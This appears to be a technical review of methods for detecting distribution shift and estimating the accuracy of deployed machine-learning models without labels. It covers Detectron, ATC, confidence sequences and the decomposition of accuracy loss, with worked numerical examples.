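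Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on new photographs collected to match CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.1), on microscope images of lymph nodes from different hospitals (Camelyon17), and on heart-disease records from different hospitals. The table shows the share of shifts that each test detected from 10 and from 50 inputs, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 inputs | Camelyon17, 10 / 50 inputs | Heart disease, 10 / 50 inputs |
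|---|---|---|---|
| KS on model outputs | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% | 13% / 46% |
| Domain classifier | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% | 15% / 98% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% | 9% / 27% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% | 24% / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |

Detectron's advantage is largest when there are few inputs. On the heart-disease records, the domain classifier matched it at about 40 inputs and the output-based test at about 100. But these results can't show how often Detectron would raise an alarm over a harmless shift, the error it is meant to avoid, because all three shifts lowered the model's accuracy and the 5% false-alarm rate applies to data with no shift.

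Disagreement is also only indirect evidence of error. An extra model may fit the source data and disagree with the deployed model even though the deployed model is right. Models can also agree on a wrong answer if the type of model is too limited, as Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if only straight-line boundaries are available, every line that fits the source data may give the same wrong answer on the new inputs. Detectron's loss could also be improved. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes an alternative that differs from it when there are more than two classes.

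Detectron has to keep the source data and train new models for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that avoids both. D3M trains the model's last layer to represent a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. At each check, it draws many versions of the predictions from that range and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the average prediction. It then compares this rate with the rates on held-out source data.

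Nguyen and colleagues tested the monitoring method D3M on both harmless and harmful changes in inputs. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to records from later half-years. The inputs changed but accuracy hardly did, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added other age groups, accuracy fell and all the methods, including D3M, detected the shift.

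On the benchmarks in the table, D3M came close to Detectron on the images but was erratic on the heart-disease records, where it detected 25% of shifts from 20 inputs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs. The comparison may favour D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues state a 10% significance level but their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%.

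When any of these tests detects no problem, the model may be fine or the sample may be too small to reveal the harm. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a non-inferiority test, a method from clinical trials. Its null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin, and the filter passes the model only if the evidence contradicts this. Instead of labels, it uses each prediction's estimated chance of being right, based on the model's confidence and related outputs.

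Pouget and colleagues set the margin to zero and ran nearly 29,000 experiments on a collection of satellite images. Accuracy had fallen by more than three points in about 8,400 of these, and the filter passed none of them. It did pass some models whose accuracy had fallen by less. The false-pass rate is guaranteed only if the operator knows how far off the estimated chances are, on average, on both source and target data. The operator can't find that out without target labels, so Pouget and colleagues recommend collecting a small labelled sample from time to time. The method does not cover label shift.

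### Tracking losses as labels arrive

An operator who has some labels can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the model's risk, or expected loss, on source and target data. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The operator chooses a tolerance, such as five percentage points, and wants an alarm only if the target risk exceeds the source risk by more than that tolerance.

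An ordinary test works if the operator collects a fixed number of labels and tests once. A monitor repeats the test whenever labels arrive, and each repeat is another chance for a false alarm. For ordinary two-sided tests at the 5% level on accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% with ten equally spaced tests and 37% with 100. If the monitor never stops, a false alarm is certain eventually.

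The Bonferroni correction can divide the 5% among an endless series of looks at the data, for example by giving half to the first look, a quarter to the second, and so on. The required evidence then grows so quickly that the bounds on the error rate stop narrowing as data accumulate. The bounds do narrow if the shares shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th look. But Podkopaev and Ramdas show that these bounds are still wider than necessary, because the correction doesn't account for how much data successive looks share.

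They use confidence sequences instead. An ordinary 95% lower bound has a 5% chance of being too high at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of lower bounds, one for each sample size, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is too high. The operator can therefore check after every label and stop at any time.

One way to construct such a sequence is by betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the model's error rate is at most 10%. Each wrong answer from the model multiplies the gambler's money by 2.8, and each right answer by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If the error rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average.

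By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. If the money reaches $20, the monitor can reject the claim at the 5% level. This takes about 20 labels if the true error rate is 30% and about 110 if it is 20%, though smaller bets would reach $20 sooner in the second case. To get a lower bound on the error rate, the monitor runs a game against every possible rate and takes the lowest rate it has not yet rejected.

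The full procedure also needs an upper bound on the source risk, calculated from labelled source data. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the target risk exceeds this upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any kind of shift, as long as the loss has a fixed range and the labelled cases are independent. However, the margin needed for this guarantee delays the alarm. In one of the simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the upper bound from 1,000 source labels was about 2.5 points above the measured source error. With a tolerance of five points, the lower bound therefore had to rise about 7.5 points above the measured source error to trigger an alarm.

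Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the monitor on MNIST digits corrupted in several ways, with the tolerance set at ten points. It raised no alarm on clean images, and the only corruption that consistently triggered an alarm was shifting the digits sideways or up and down. Shifting is arguably the mildest of the corruptions to a human eye, so a person inspecting the inputs would probably have misjudged which change was harmful.

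If the target data keep changing, the procedure tracks the average risk since deployment, which can react slowly. The earlier model was right 90% of the time for a hundred days and then 60% of the time. With a tolerance of five percentage points, its average error rate reaches the 15% limit 20 days after the drop, even if every label arrives immediately. The operator can avoid this by starting a new test every day and acting on the first one to raise an alarm, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the first one comes after at least 1,000 days on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related detector and shows that its expected delay is longer when the rise in risk is smaller.

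The labels can arrive late, but they must still represent the cases that the operator cares about, which selective labels often don't.

When true labels are expensive, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding synthetic labels from a second model, such as a language model acting as a judge, and correcting their bias with a small set of true labels. Suppose the synthetic labels give the deployed model an error rate of 8% on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 cases with true labels, they give a rate of 10%, while the real rate is 15%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (15% − 10%) = 13%. This estimate is right on average however poor the synthetic labels are, provided that the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. Accurate synthetic labels make it more precise,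 so the monitor can raise an alarm sooner.

### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

In the taxi recession, neither the rides nor the model's predictions change, so tests on inputs or outputs can't detect the recession. Detectron would train its extra models on the same source labels and the same rides, so they would disagree as much as they would without the recession. Each of these tests would raise an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate, even with more rides.

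A real recession would probably change the rides too, perhaps by reducing trips to expensive restaurants. An input test might then raise an alarm during the failure, but the rides could have changed in the same way without any change in tipping. We can tell the two cases apart only by looking at the tips. If the model's error rate rose from 10% to 30%, the gambler's bets would reveal the increase after about 20 randomly chosen rides.

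Even then, a rise in errors does not prove concept shift, because covariate shift can also bring in more cases that are hard for the model. *What Changed?* (2026) used artificial data streams to test several detectors that track a model's errors. Two of them raised false alarms on unchanged data at every setting tried. The others could be tuned to avoid this, but they still raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, and an engineer would take those alarms as a reason to retrain. One of them, ADWIN, also missed 60% of the real concept shifts in one type of stream. The paper's own monitor made no mistakes, but this result covers only ten random runs on these artificial streams.

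## How accurate is the model now, before labels arrive?

A test on the inputs can show that taxi rides have changed, but not what share of this week's tip predictions are right. Several methods estimate that share from unlabelled target data and a labelled source sample. Because unlabelled data can leave accuracy undetermined, each method must make an assumption, and it still returns a plausible number when that assumption is false.

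### Reweighting old errors

Importance weighting takes the errors that the model made on labelled source data and adjusts them to the new mix of inputs. For n source cases,

estimated error = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ], with w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x),

where 1[…] equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The earlier calculation for patients with and without a clinical sign used this formula with only two possible inputs. Photographs and hospital records rarely repeat, so the analyst has to estimate w, for example with a domain classifier. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of old and new records gives a record a 75% chance of being new, that record's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

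The method assumes covariate shift, so it fails under label shift and concept shift. It also fails under covariate shift if the target data contain a kind of input that the source data lack, because there are no source cases of that kind to reweight. If such inputs are present but rare in the source data, the estimate is noisy. For example, if 10 of 1,000 source cases have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of about 0.5, the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 40. The estimate is then roughly as noisy as one from 40 labeled cases.

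### Estimates from confidence

The average confidence method estimates accuracy as the mean probability that a model assigns to its answers. If the mean is 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 90%. The estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on the target data, at least on average. Models calibrated on source data often become overconfident on shifted data, which makes the estimate too high.

Difference of confidences assumes only that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same. It starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

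accuracy_T = accuracy_S − (confidence_S − confidence_T).

A model that is five points overconfident on both source and target data causes no error in the accuracy estimate. If its overconfidence grows to fifteen points on the target data, the estimate is ten points too high.

Garg and colleagues proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which counts the cases that score below a threshold instead of averaging the model's confidence. The score must tend to be higher when the model is right, as with the confidence itself or the negative entropy of the class probabilities. The analyst sets the threshold on labelled source data that the model did not train on, so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate on that data. The share of target cases below the same threshold is the estimated error on the target data.

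Suppose the model's confidences on ten validation cases are 0.51, 0.58, 0.66, 0.72, 0.80, 0.86, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99, and two of its answers are wrong. ATC therefore sets the threshold so that two cases fall below it, which puts it between 0.58 and 0.66. In deployment, the model gives ten new cases confidences of 0.51, 0.53, 0.55, 0.57, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.98. Four of these are below the threshold, so ATC estimates an error rate of 40%.

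The other methods give quite different answers for the same cases. To apply importance weighting, we can divide the cases into those below and above ATC's threshold. If the two validation errors had confidences of 0.51 and 0.72, the model was wrong on one of the two validation cases below the threshold and one of the eight above it.

| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 100% − 73.3% | 26.7% |
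| Difference of confidences | 20% + (79.3% − 73.3%) | 26.0% |
| Importance weighting by confidence | 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 12.5% | 27.5% |
| ATC | 4 of 10 cases below the threshold | 40% |

ATC is exactly right when the number of right answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it, because the two cancel out. The validation cases had one of each. If the error rates on either side of the threshold stayed the same in deployment, the true error would be 27.5% and ATC would be much too pessimistic. But overconfident models make more errors above the threshold, which can restore the balance. With two right answers below the threshold and two wrong answers above it, the true error is 40%, which matches ATC's estimate. This may partly explain why ATC often does better than methods that take the model's confidence more literally.

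All four methods fail under concept shift. If the right answers to the ten deployment cases change while the inputs stay the same, the model's confidences don't change. Four cases still fall below the threshold, so ATC still estimates a 40% error rate, whether the model is wrong about all ten cases or none.

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is accurate in one artificial setting. An everyday version would be a classifier that tells cows from camels partly by shape, which is always reliable, and partly by background, which usually matches the animal. ATC's threshold remains correct if deployment changes only how often the background matches the animal, but ATC overestimates accuracy if the animals with the clearest shapes also disappear from the data.

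### Estimates from disagreement

Another approach is to train a second model on the same data with different random choices, such as the initial weights, and count how often the two disagree on the target data. The disagreement rate is the estimate of the error rate.

The method treats these two rates as equal because it assumes that the answers of retrained models vary in the same proportions as the labels. Suppose 80% of inputs of a certain kind belong to class A and 20% to class B, and retrained models also answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, independently of the true class. A model then errs at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, and two models disagree at the same rate. If every training run learns the same mistake, however, the models agree with each other and the estimated error is close to zero.

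A less direct way to use disagreement relies on agreement on the line, a pattern Baek and colleagues described in 2022. When the accuracy of many networks on the source data is plotted against their accuracy on a given target set, using a suitable scale, the points often lie close to a straight line. When they do, the rates at which pairs of networks agree on the two datasets tend to lie close to the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an analyst can find the line from agreement rates and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy.

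For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 80% of source cases and 60% of target cases, and another pair on 90% and 75%. The line through these points is target = 1.5 × source − 60, so a network with 86% source accuracy would have an estimated target accuracy of 69%. In practice, analysts use more pairs and first transform the percentages with the inverse normal distribution function. The method requires several models, and a new shift may not follow the pattern. Concept shift can also change every model's accuracy without changing any agreement rate.

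Some analysts prefer an upper limit on the error to a single estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) compute one using a critic, an extra model trained to agree with the deployed model on source data and disagree with it on target data. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's disagreement rate on the target data minus its rate on the source data. If the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of source cases and 22% of target cases, the discrepancy is 19 points. If the model's source error is 10%, the bound on its target error is then 10% + 19% = 29%, plus a margin for sampling error.

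The model's error on the target data equals its error on the source data plus the increase between them. If a fixed rule generates the true labels, that increase is the rule's disagreement discrepancy with the model, so the bound holds if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large. This condition can fail if the critic is poorly trained or if concept shift changes the rule. Under concept shift with unchanged inputs, the bound stays close to the old error rate however far the real error rises.

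### How far off were the estimates?

In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared ATC with older estimators on image and text collections, measuring the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy. The shifted data included satellite images, artificially corrupted photographs and newly collected versions of old test sets. ATC's estimates were typically two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. On natural variations of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, ATC with negative entropy was off by an average of 0.8 points, compared with about 6 points for each of the others.

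ATC's advantage over the other methods varied. On Amazon product reviews, its accuracy estimates were off by 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 for difference of confidences and 17.9 for disagreement, though disagreement had been the best of the older methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

All the methods estimated accuracy poorly when familiar classes contained unfamiliar subpopulations, such as breeds of dog that were missing from the training data. ATC's average error was 11.4 points on a task with 17 classes of living things and 18.3 points on one with 26 classes of objects. The other methods were off by 24 to 32 points on these tasks. An operator who relied on such an estimate could easily keep using a model that should be withdrawn.

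In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran the older estimators with some different networks and with versions saved at different stages of training. The table compares the average errors, in percentage points, for average confidence and for ATC with negative entropy.

| Data | Average confidence, Garg and colleagues | ATC, Garg and colleagues | Average confidence, Li and colleagues | ATC, Li and colleagues |
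|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 14.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| ImageNet, natural variations | 6.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

ATC still did better on average over all 18 test settings used by Li and colleagues, with an error of 8.5 points against 12.3 for average confidence. But average confidence did better on the digits, and ATC lost its advantage on CIFAR-10. The digit experiments used different networks (fully connected in 2022 and small convolutional in 2026), which may explain part of the reversal. So a method's error on one network can be a poor guide to its error on another, even with similar data.

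### Confidence and the spread of predictions

A model can be very confident and still useless if it puts almost every input in the same class. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines confidence with dispersity, a measure of how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. Its best measure is the nuclear norm of the matrix of predicted probabilities, which has one row per input and one column per class. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and the paper divides it by √(min(n,k) · n) for n inputs and k classes.

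For example, a model might sort four inputs into two classes. If it is certain of every answer and puts two inputs in each class, the score is 1. If it is equally certain but puts all four in the same class, the score is 0.71, although average confidence is 100% in both cases. If it gives each class a probability of one half for every input, the score is 0.5.

Deng and colleagues tested twelve measures on four image benchmarks and reported R², the share of the variation in true accuracy that a straight-line fit to the measure explains. R² averaged 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.891 for ATC and 0.863 for average confidence. The gap between the nuclear norm and ATC was much larger for some image networks, such as ConvNeXt, where R² on corrupted ImageNet photographs was 0.967 for the nuclear norm and 0.409 for ATC. On another set of corruptions, which imitate effects such as fog and camera blur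 in three dimensions, ATC was slightly better on average than the nuclear norm.

These figures aren't directly comparable with errors in percentage points. A high R² means the score moves with accuracy, but the analyst still needs a fitted line to convert a score of 0.8, for example, into an accuracy. Deng and colleagues fitted the line on artificially corrupted images with known labels, and several real test sets fell close to it. Using the line also assumes that accuracy and the score are related in the same way under real shifts as under the artificial corruptions.

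The score also works best when the true classes are fairly balanced. Fraud detection is an extreme case of imbalance, because nearly all payments are legitimate. Deng and colleagues made some classes rarer than others and found that the combined measures became less reliable when the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many examples as the most common one. Average confidence and difference of confidences continued to work well in this test.

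Operators sometimes only need to choose the best of several models, so they don't have to convert the score into an accuracy. The nuclear norm ranked models well on the Camelyon17 microscope images. Its rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.77, where 1 means a perfect ranking, compared with 0.11 for ATC. On ImageNet and its variants, ATC was marginally better, at 0.94 against 0.935.

### Help from other models

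The estimators so far depend mostly on the deployed model or on models trained with the same data, so shared mistakes are hard to detect. Li and colleagues' method, FRAP, also uses CLIP, a general-purpose "foundation model" trained on a very large and varied collection of data. CLIP scores how well an image matches a written description of each class. FRAP first rescales these scores so that CLIP's probabilities are as close as possible to the deployed model's. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.

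Suppose the deployed model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while CLIP gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The deployed model's weight is 0.9/1.7 = 0.53 and CLIP's is 0.8/1.7 = 0.47, so the combined probabilities are 0.57 for "cat" and 0.43 for "dog". FRAP multiplies each class's combined probability by the deployed model's probability for that class and adds the results, for a score of 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.56. If CLIP had given "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, the score would have been 0.78. FRAP then sets a threshold on labelled source data and counts the target cases that score below it, as ATC does.

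FRAP's average error over the 18 settings was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the next best method. FRAP was the best method in only 6 settings. On corrupted images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it was off by 10 points, while one of the older methods was off by 3. With SigLIP, a similar foundation model, FRAP's average error rose to 7.3 points.

When Li and colleagues also replaced the foundation model with random probabilities, the average error was 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's 8.5. Using CLIP therefore reduces the error by about 1.6 points, and much of FRAP's accuracy comes from the deployed model and the threshold. A foundation model could in principle detect the deployed model's errors because it learned from other data, but only if it can predict the correct labels itself. CLIP can't do that for how New Yorkers tip in a recession.

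Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, train a separate network, MetaEvaluator, to predict other models' accuracy. It learns from reference models whose accuracies on many synthetic datasets are known. Its inputs are three measures of how much a model's internal representations of a dataset differ from those of its training data, and a context vector, which is a short list of numbers that describes the model. For a new model, MetaEvaluator adjusts only this vector, using labelled synthetic datasets, and then estimates the model's accuracy on the unlabelled target data.

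Pham and colleagues tested MetaEvaluator on image classification and on Text2SQL, the task of turning questions into database queries. Its average error was 3.8 points on images and 3.7 on queries, while ATC was off by 17.5 and 17.7 points. For five language models that returned only text, MetaEvaluator used a separate network to represent their outputs and had an average error of 4.7 points.

The comparison favoured MetaEvaluator, which had labelled synthetic examples for each new model, whereas ATC's threshold came from source data. A better baseline is a simple method that averaged the new model's known accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets. That method's error was 10.2 points on both tasks, so the learned network did improve the estimates. But the paper's results table contains at least one mistake, since the printed average for a competing method doesn't match its five values.

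MetaEvaluator also depends on synthetic shifts resembling real ones. Garg and colleagues showed the risk with a simpler method. They fitted a line relating difference of confidences to true accuracy on familiar subpopulations, then applied it to unfamiliar ones. This reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without such fitting.

### Has accuracy fallen by more than we can tolerate?

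Operators often have to make a decision that doesn't require an exact accuracy figure. Pouget and colleagues' Suitability Filter, from the previous section, tests only whether accuracy has fallen by more than a permitted margin. It computes twelve quantities from the model's outputs, including the confidence, the entropy and the gap between the two highest scores. A logistic regression fitted to labelled source data combines these to estimate each prediction's chance of being right. The filter then compares the average estimate on source cases with the average on target cases.

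With a margin of zero, the filter was correct 92% of the time on satellite images from outside the source distribution and 98% of the time on shifted microscope images of cells. It wrongly passed about 2% and 3% of the unsuitable cases, respectively. On the satellite images, it passed more than 80% of models whose accuracy had risen by more than three points, and all those whose accuracy had risen by more than six. An operator who would accept unchanged accuracy should choose a margin above zero, because at zero and a 5% significance level, a well-calibrated filter would pass a model with exactly the old accuracy only about one time in twenty.

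A few target labels can correct the margin. Let Δ be the average estimated probability of being right minus the actual accuracy. The corrected margin is

m′ = m + Δ_source − Δ_target.

Suppose the operator permits a loss of five points. If the filter is accurate on source data but four points too optimistic on target data, the corrected margin is one point. The labelled sample has to be large enough to measure this four-point error reliably. With 100 labels and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is also four points.

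### Buying a few labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with guesses about a much larger unlabelled one. Let e be 1 if the deployed model is wrong about a case and 0 if it is right, and let g be any guess at e, such as one minus the model's confidence. With N unlabelled cases and n labelled ones from the same target data, the estimated error is

(average of g over the N cases) + (average of e − g over the n cases).

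The synthetic-label monitor in the previous section used this formula. The labels come from the target data, so the method works under any kind of shift, including concept shift.

How much the synthetic labels help depends on how well they identify the cases the model gets wrong. In the earlier example, where the real error rate was 15% and the synthetic labels gave 10%, the 200 true labels alone would give a standard error of 2.5 points. If every case that the synthetic labels mark as wrong really is wrong, the combined estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points, which would take about 520 true labels to match without them. If the synthetic labels mark cases at random, the standard error is 3.3 points, which is worse than using the true labels alone. A refinement multiplies g by a factor estimated from the labelled cases. When the synthetic labels are useless, this factor is near zero,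 and the result is close to the ordinary estimate from the true labels.

Active testing chooses which cases to label. Suppose the model errs on 50% of doubtful cases, which make up 10% of target cases, and on 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is then 6.8%. A random sample of 100 labels estimates this rate with a standard error of 2.5 points. Labelling 28 doubtful cases and 72 others reduces the standard error to 1.8 points, about as good as 200 random labels. The analyst must weight the two groups by their true shares (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%). The raw error rate among the 100 labelled cases would be about 15%, because doubtful cases are overrepresented.

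If the model becomes overconfident and errors rise among the supposedly safe cases, this estimate gets noisier but stays right on average. Some versions of active testing are not right on average. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) examines one that groups cases by predicted class and starts with an initial estimate of each group's accuracy based on the model's confidence. With few labels, that initial estimate strongly influences the result.

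Zhu and colleagues ran this method and random sampling 100 times each on five collections of images and texts. They also tested an adapted version on exam questions in five subjects, answered by the language model GPT-4o mini. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of the typical error of a single run, in percentage points.

| Data | Active testing, 60 labels | Random sampling, 60 labels | Active testing, 80 labels | Random sampling, 80 labels |
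|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 7.5 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Newsgroup messages | 3.6 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Physics questions | 4.9 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 5.6 |

On CIFAR-100, random sampling was clearly better. On ImageNet, active testing had the smaller error, but 20 more labels barely reduced that error. This suggests bias, since random error shrinks as labels accumulate.

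Researchers usually judge such estimators by RMSE or by a significance test of whether the average estimate differs from the true accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that the two criteria favoured different methods in 22 of 30 comparisons. RMSE can hide a persistent bias if the random error is small enough, while a very consistent estimator can fail the significance test because of a trivial bias. With 20 labels on the newsgroup messages, for example, active testing failed the test (p = 0.044) even though its average estimate was very close to the true accuracy.

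Zhu and colleagues propose a test with a tolerance ε instead. An estimator passes if

|bias| + t · s/√N < ε,

where s is the standard deviation of its estimates over N runs and t is a critical value from the t-distribution. This lets the analyst accept a bias too small to matter. However, their procedure for choosing the tolerance automatically sets ε = δ + t · s/√N, where δ is a fixed margin. The terms containing s then cancel, and the test only checks whether the bias is smaller than δ. It ignores how much the estimates vary from run to run.

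On the physics questions, the procedure set a margin of 0.78 points, and active testing failed the test at 35 labels because of its bias. But an operator who buys one set of 60 labels gets only one estimate, and active testing's typical error was still smaller than random sampling's, at 4.9 points against 6.1. The bias would matter more to an operator who averages estimates over many weeks, since averaging reduces the random error but not the bias.

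## Why has accuracy fallen?

When a model's accuracy falls, say from 92% to 76%, the right repair depends on the cause. If the model now receives more of the kinds of cases it has always handled poorly, engineers may be able to retrain it on data they already have. If the same inputs now have different labels, they need new data. Most methods for explaining a fall compare labelled source data with labelled target data, so engineers can't use them until some target data has been labelled.

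### Three parts of a loss

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the rise in a model's error into three parts. An invented version of the taxi model shows how the division works.

| Rides | Share of source | Share of target | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 80% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Airport | 20% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
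| Suburban | 0% | 20% | unknown | 50% |

The overall error rises from 8% to 24%. To find out how much of this comes from a changed relation between rides and tips, we have to compare source and target errors on the same mix of rides. That is impossible for suburban rides, because the source data contain none. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution, which favours inputs that are common in both datasets:

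s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the source and target data. In this example, the shared distribution is two-thirds city rides and one-third airport rides. We can then move from source to target one step at a time:

| Mix of rides | Errors on each kind of ride | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 8% |
| Shared | Source | 10% |
| Shared | Target | 15% |
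| Target | Target | 24% |

Of the 16-point rise, 2 points come from a larger share of rides that were already hard, 5 from the changed relation, and 9 from rides that were rare or absent in the source data.

For photographs or hospital records, the analyst estimates the shared distribution using a domain classifier trained on equal numbers of old and new cases. Each old case gets a weight proportional to the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case gets a weight proportional to the probability that it is old. Cases that are easy to classify correctly therefore get little weight. Before rescaling, these weights cannot exceed 1, whereas ordinary importance weights can become very large.

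The boundaries between the parts are somewhat arbitrary because other shared distributions are possible, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between "already hard" and "new" cases may not mean much. The changed-relation part covers only cases that appear in both datasets, so if suburban riders have changed their tipping habits too, the calculation attributes that loss to unfamiliar rides.

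Cai and colleagues tested whether the decomposition leads to useful repairs. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using education as an input. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The decomposition attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. When they retrained the model on West Virginia's data with education included, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

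Another model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, was 66% accurate on the general population. The decomposition pointed to unfamiliar inputs, and training on all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, cases that were already hard accounted for more of the drop, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. But Cai and colleagues created these shifts themselves, and in each case they report only the repair that matches the diagnosis, so the results don't show how much worse a mismatched repair would have been.

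The decomposition can also explain why a repair failed. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite-image classifier trained so that its internal features were similar for old and new images. This training reduced the accuracy lost to changed features, but it made the relation between features and labels less stable, and the classifier was no more accurate on new images than an ordinary one.

### How often does the relation change?

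In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this decomposition to WhyShift, a benchmark of five US census and traffic datasets. They trained models in one place and tested them in others. In 87% of the pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than eight points, the changed relation accounted for over half of the fall. The exact share is uncertain, because the paper's introduction puts it at 80%, and the paper gives 169 as both the number of all pairs and the number with large falls. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a version of the study revised in 2025, extends it to eight datasets and 172 pairs. In it, changes in the relation are still the most common kind of shift, and algorithms designed to withstand shifts do no better than ordinary ones.

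Liu and colleagues suggest that tabular data often lack features that affect the label, such as local economic conditions. If those conditions differ between two places, people with the same recorded features will have different outcomes. Liu and colleagues expect this problem to be rarer with images, because a photograph usually contains most of the information needed to label it.

These results mostly compare places, but an operator usually follows one model over time. A model of public health insurance in New York lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and the changed relation accounted for only 13% of that loss. The 87% figure may therefore be a poor guide for a model that is still used where it was trained.

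WhyShift also tests ways to repair a model. A model trained in California to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, mostly because the relation between people's characteristics and their income was different there. To find where the relation differed most, Liu and colleagues fitted a separate model to each place's data, giving more weight to the kinds of people found in both, and looked for people on whom the two models disagreed. Many were college graduates in fields such as business, law and education. Adding 250 labelled examples from this group to the training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 chosen at random.

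The researchers guessed that earnings in these jobs depended on language, so they added a feature for proficiency in English. The loss fell to 2.1 points. The same feature made no significant difference when they applied the Californian model to South Dakota. The decomposition had shown where to look, but the researchers needed their own knowledge to suggest language as the cause.

### Attribution by causal mechanism

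The three-part decomposition treats all the inputs as a single block. To find out which inputs matter, *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. Each variable has a mechanism, which is how its distribution depends on its direct causes. In a hospital, for example, one mechanism might describe how blood pressure depends on age.

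The joint distribution of the data is the product of these mechanisms, so an analyst can replace one mechanism with its target version, leave the others unchanged, and estimate the model's accuracy on the resulting distribution by reweighting source cases. Suppose two mechanisms, A and B, have changed.

| Mechanisms changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| A only | 84% |
| B only | 88% |
| A and B | 76% |

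Changing A alone lowers accuracy by 6 points and changing B alone lowers it by 2, but changing both lowers it by 14. How much of the loss we attribute to each therefore depends on which changes first. A accounts for 6 points if it changes first and 12 if it changes second, while B accounts for 2 or 8. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages over the possible orders. It gives A (6 + 12)/2 = 9 points and B (2 + 8)/2 = 5, which add up to the full loss. Ten mechanisms would have 1,024 combinations of changed and unchanged mechanisms, so analysts use approximations for large graphs.

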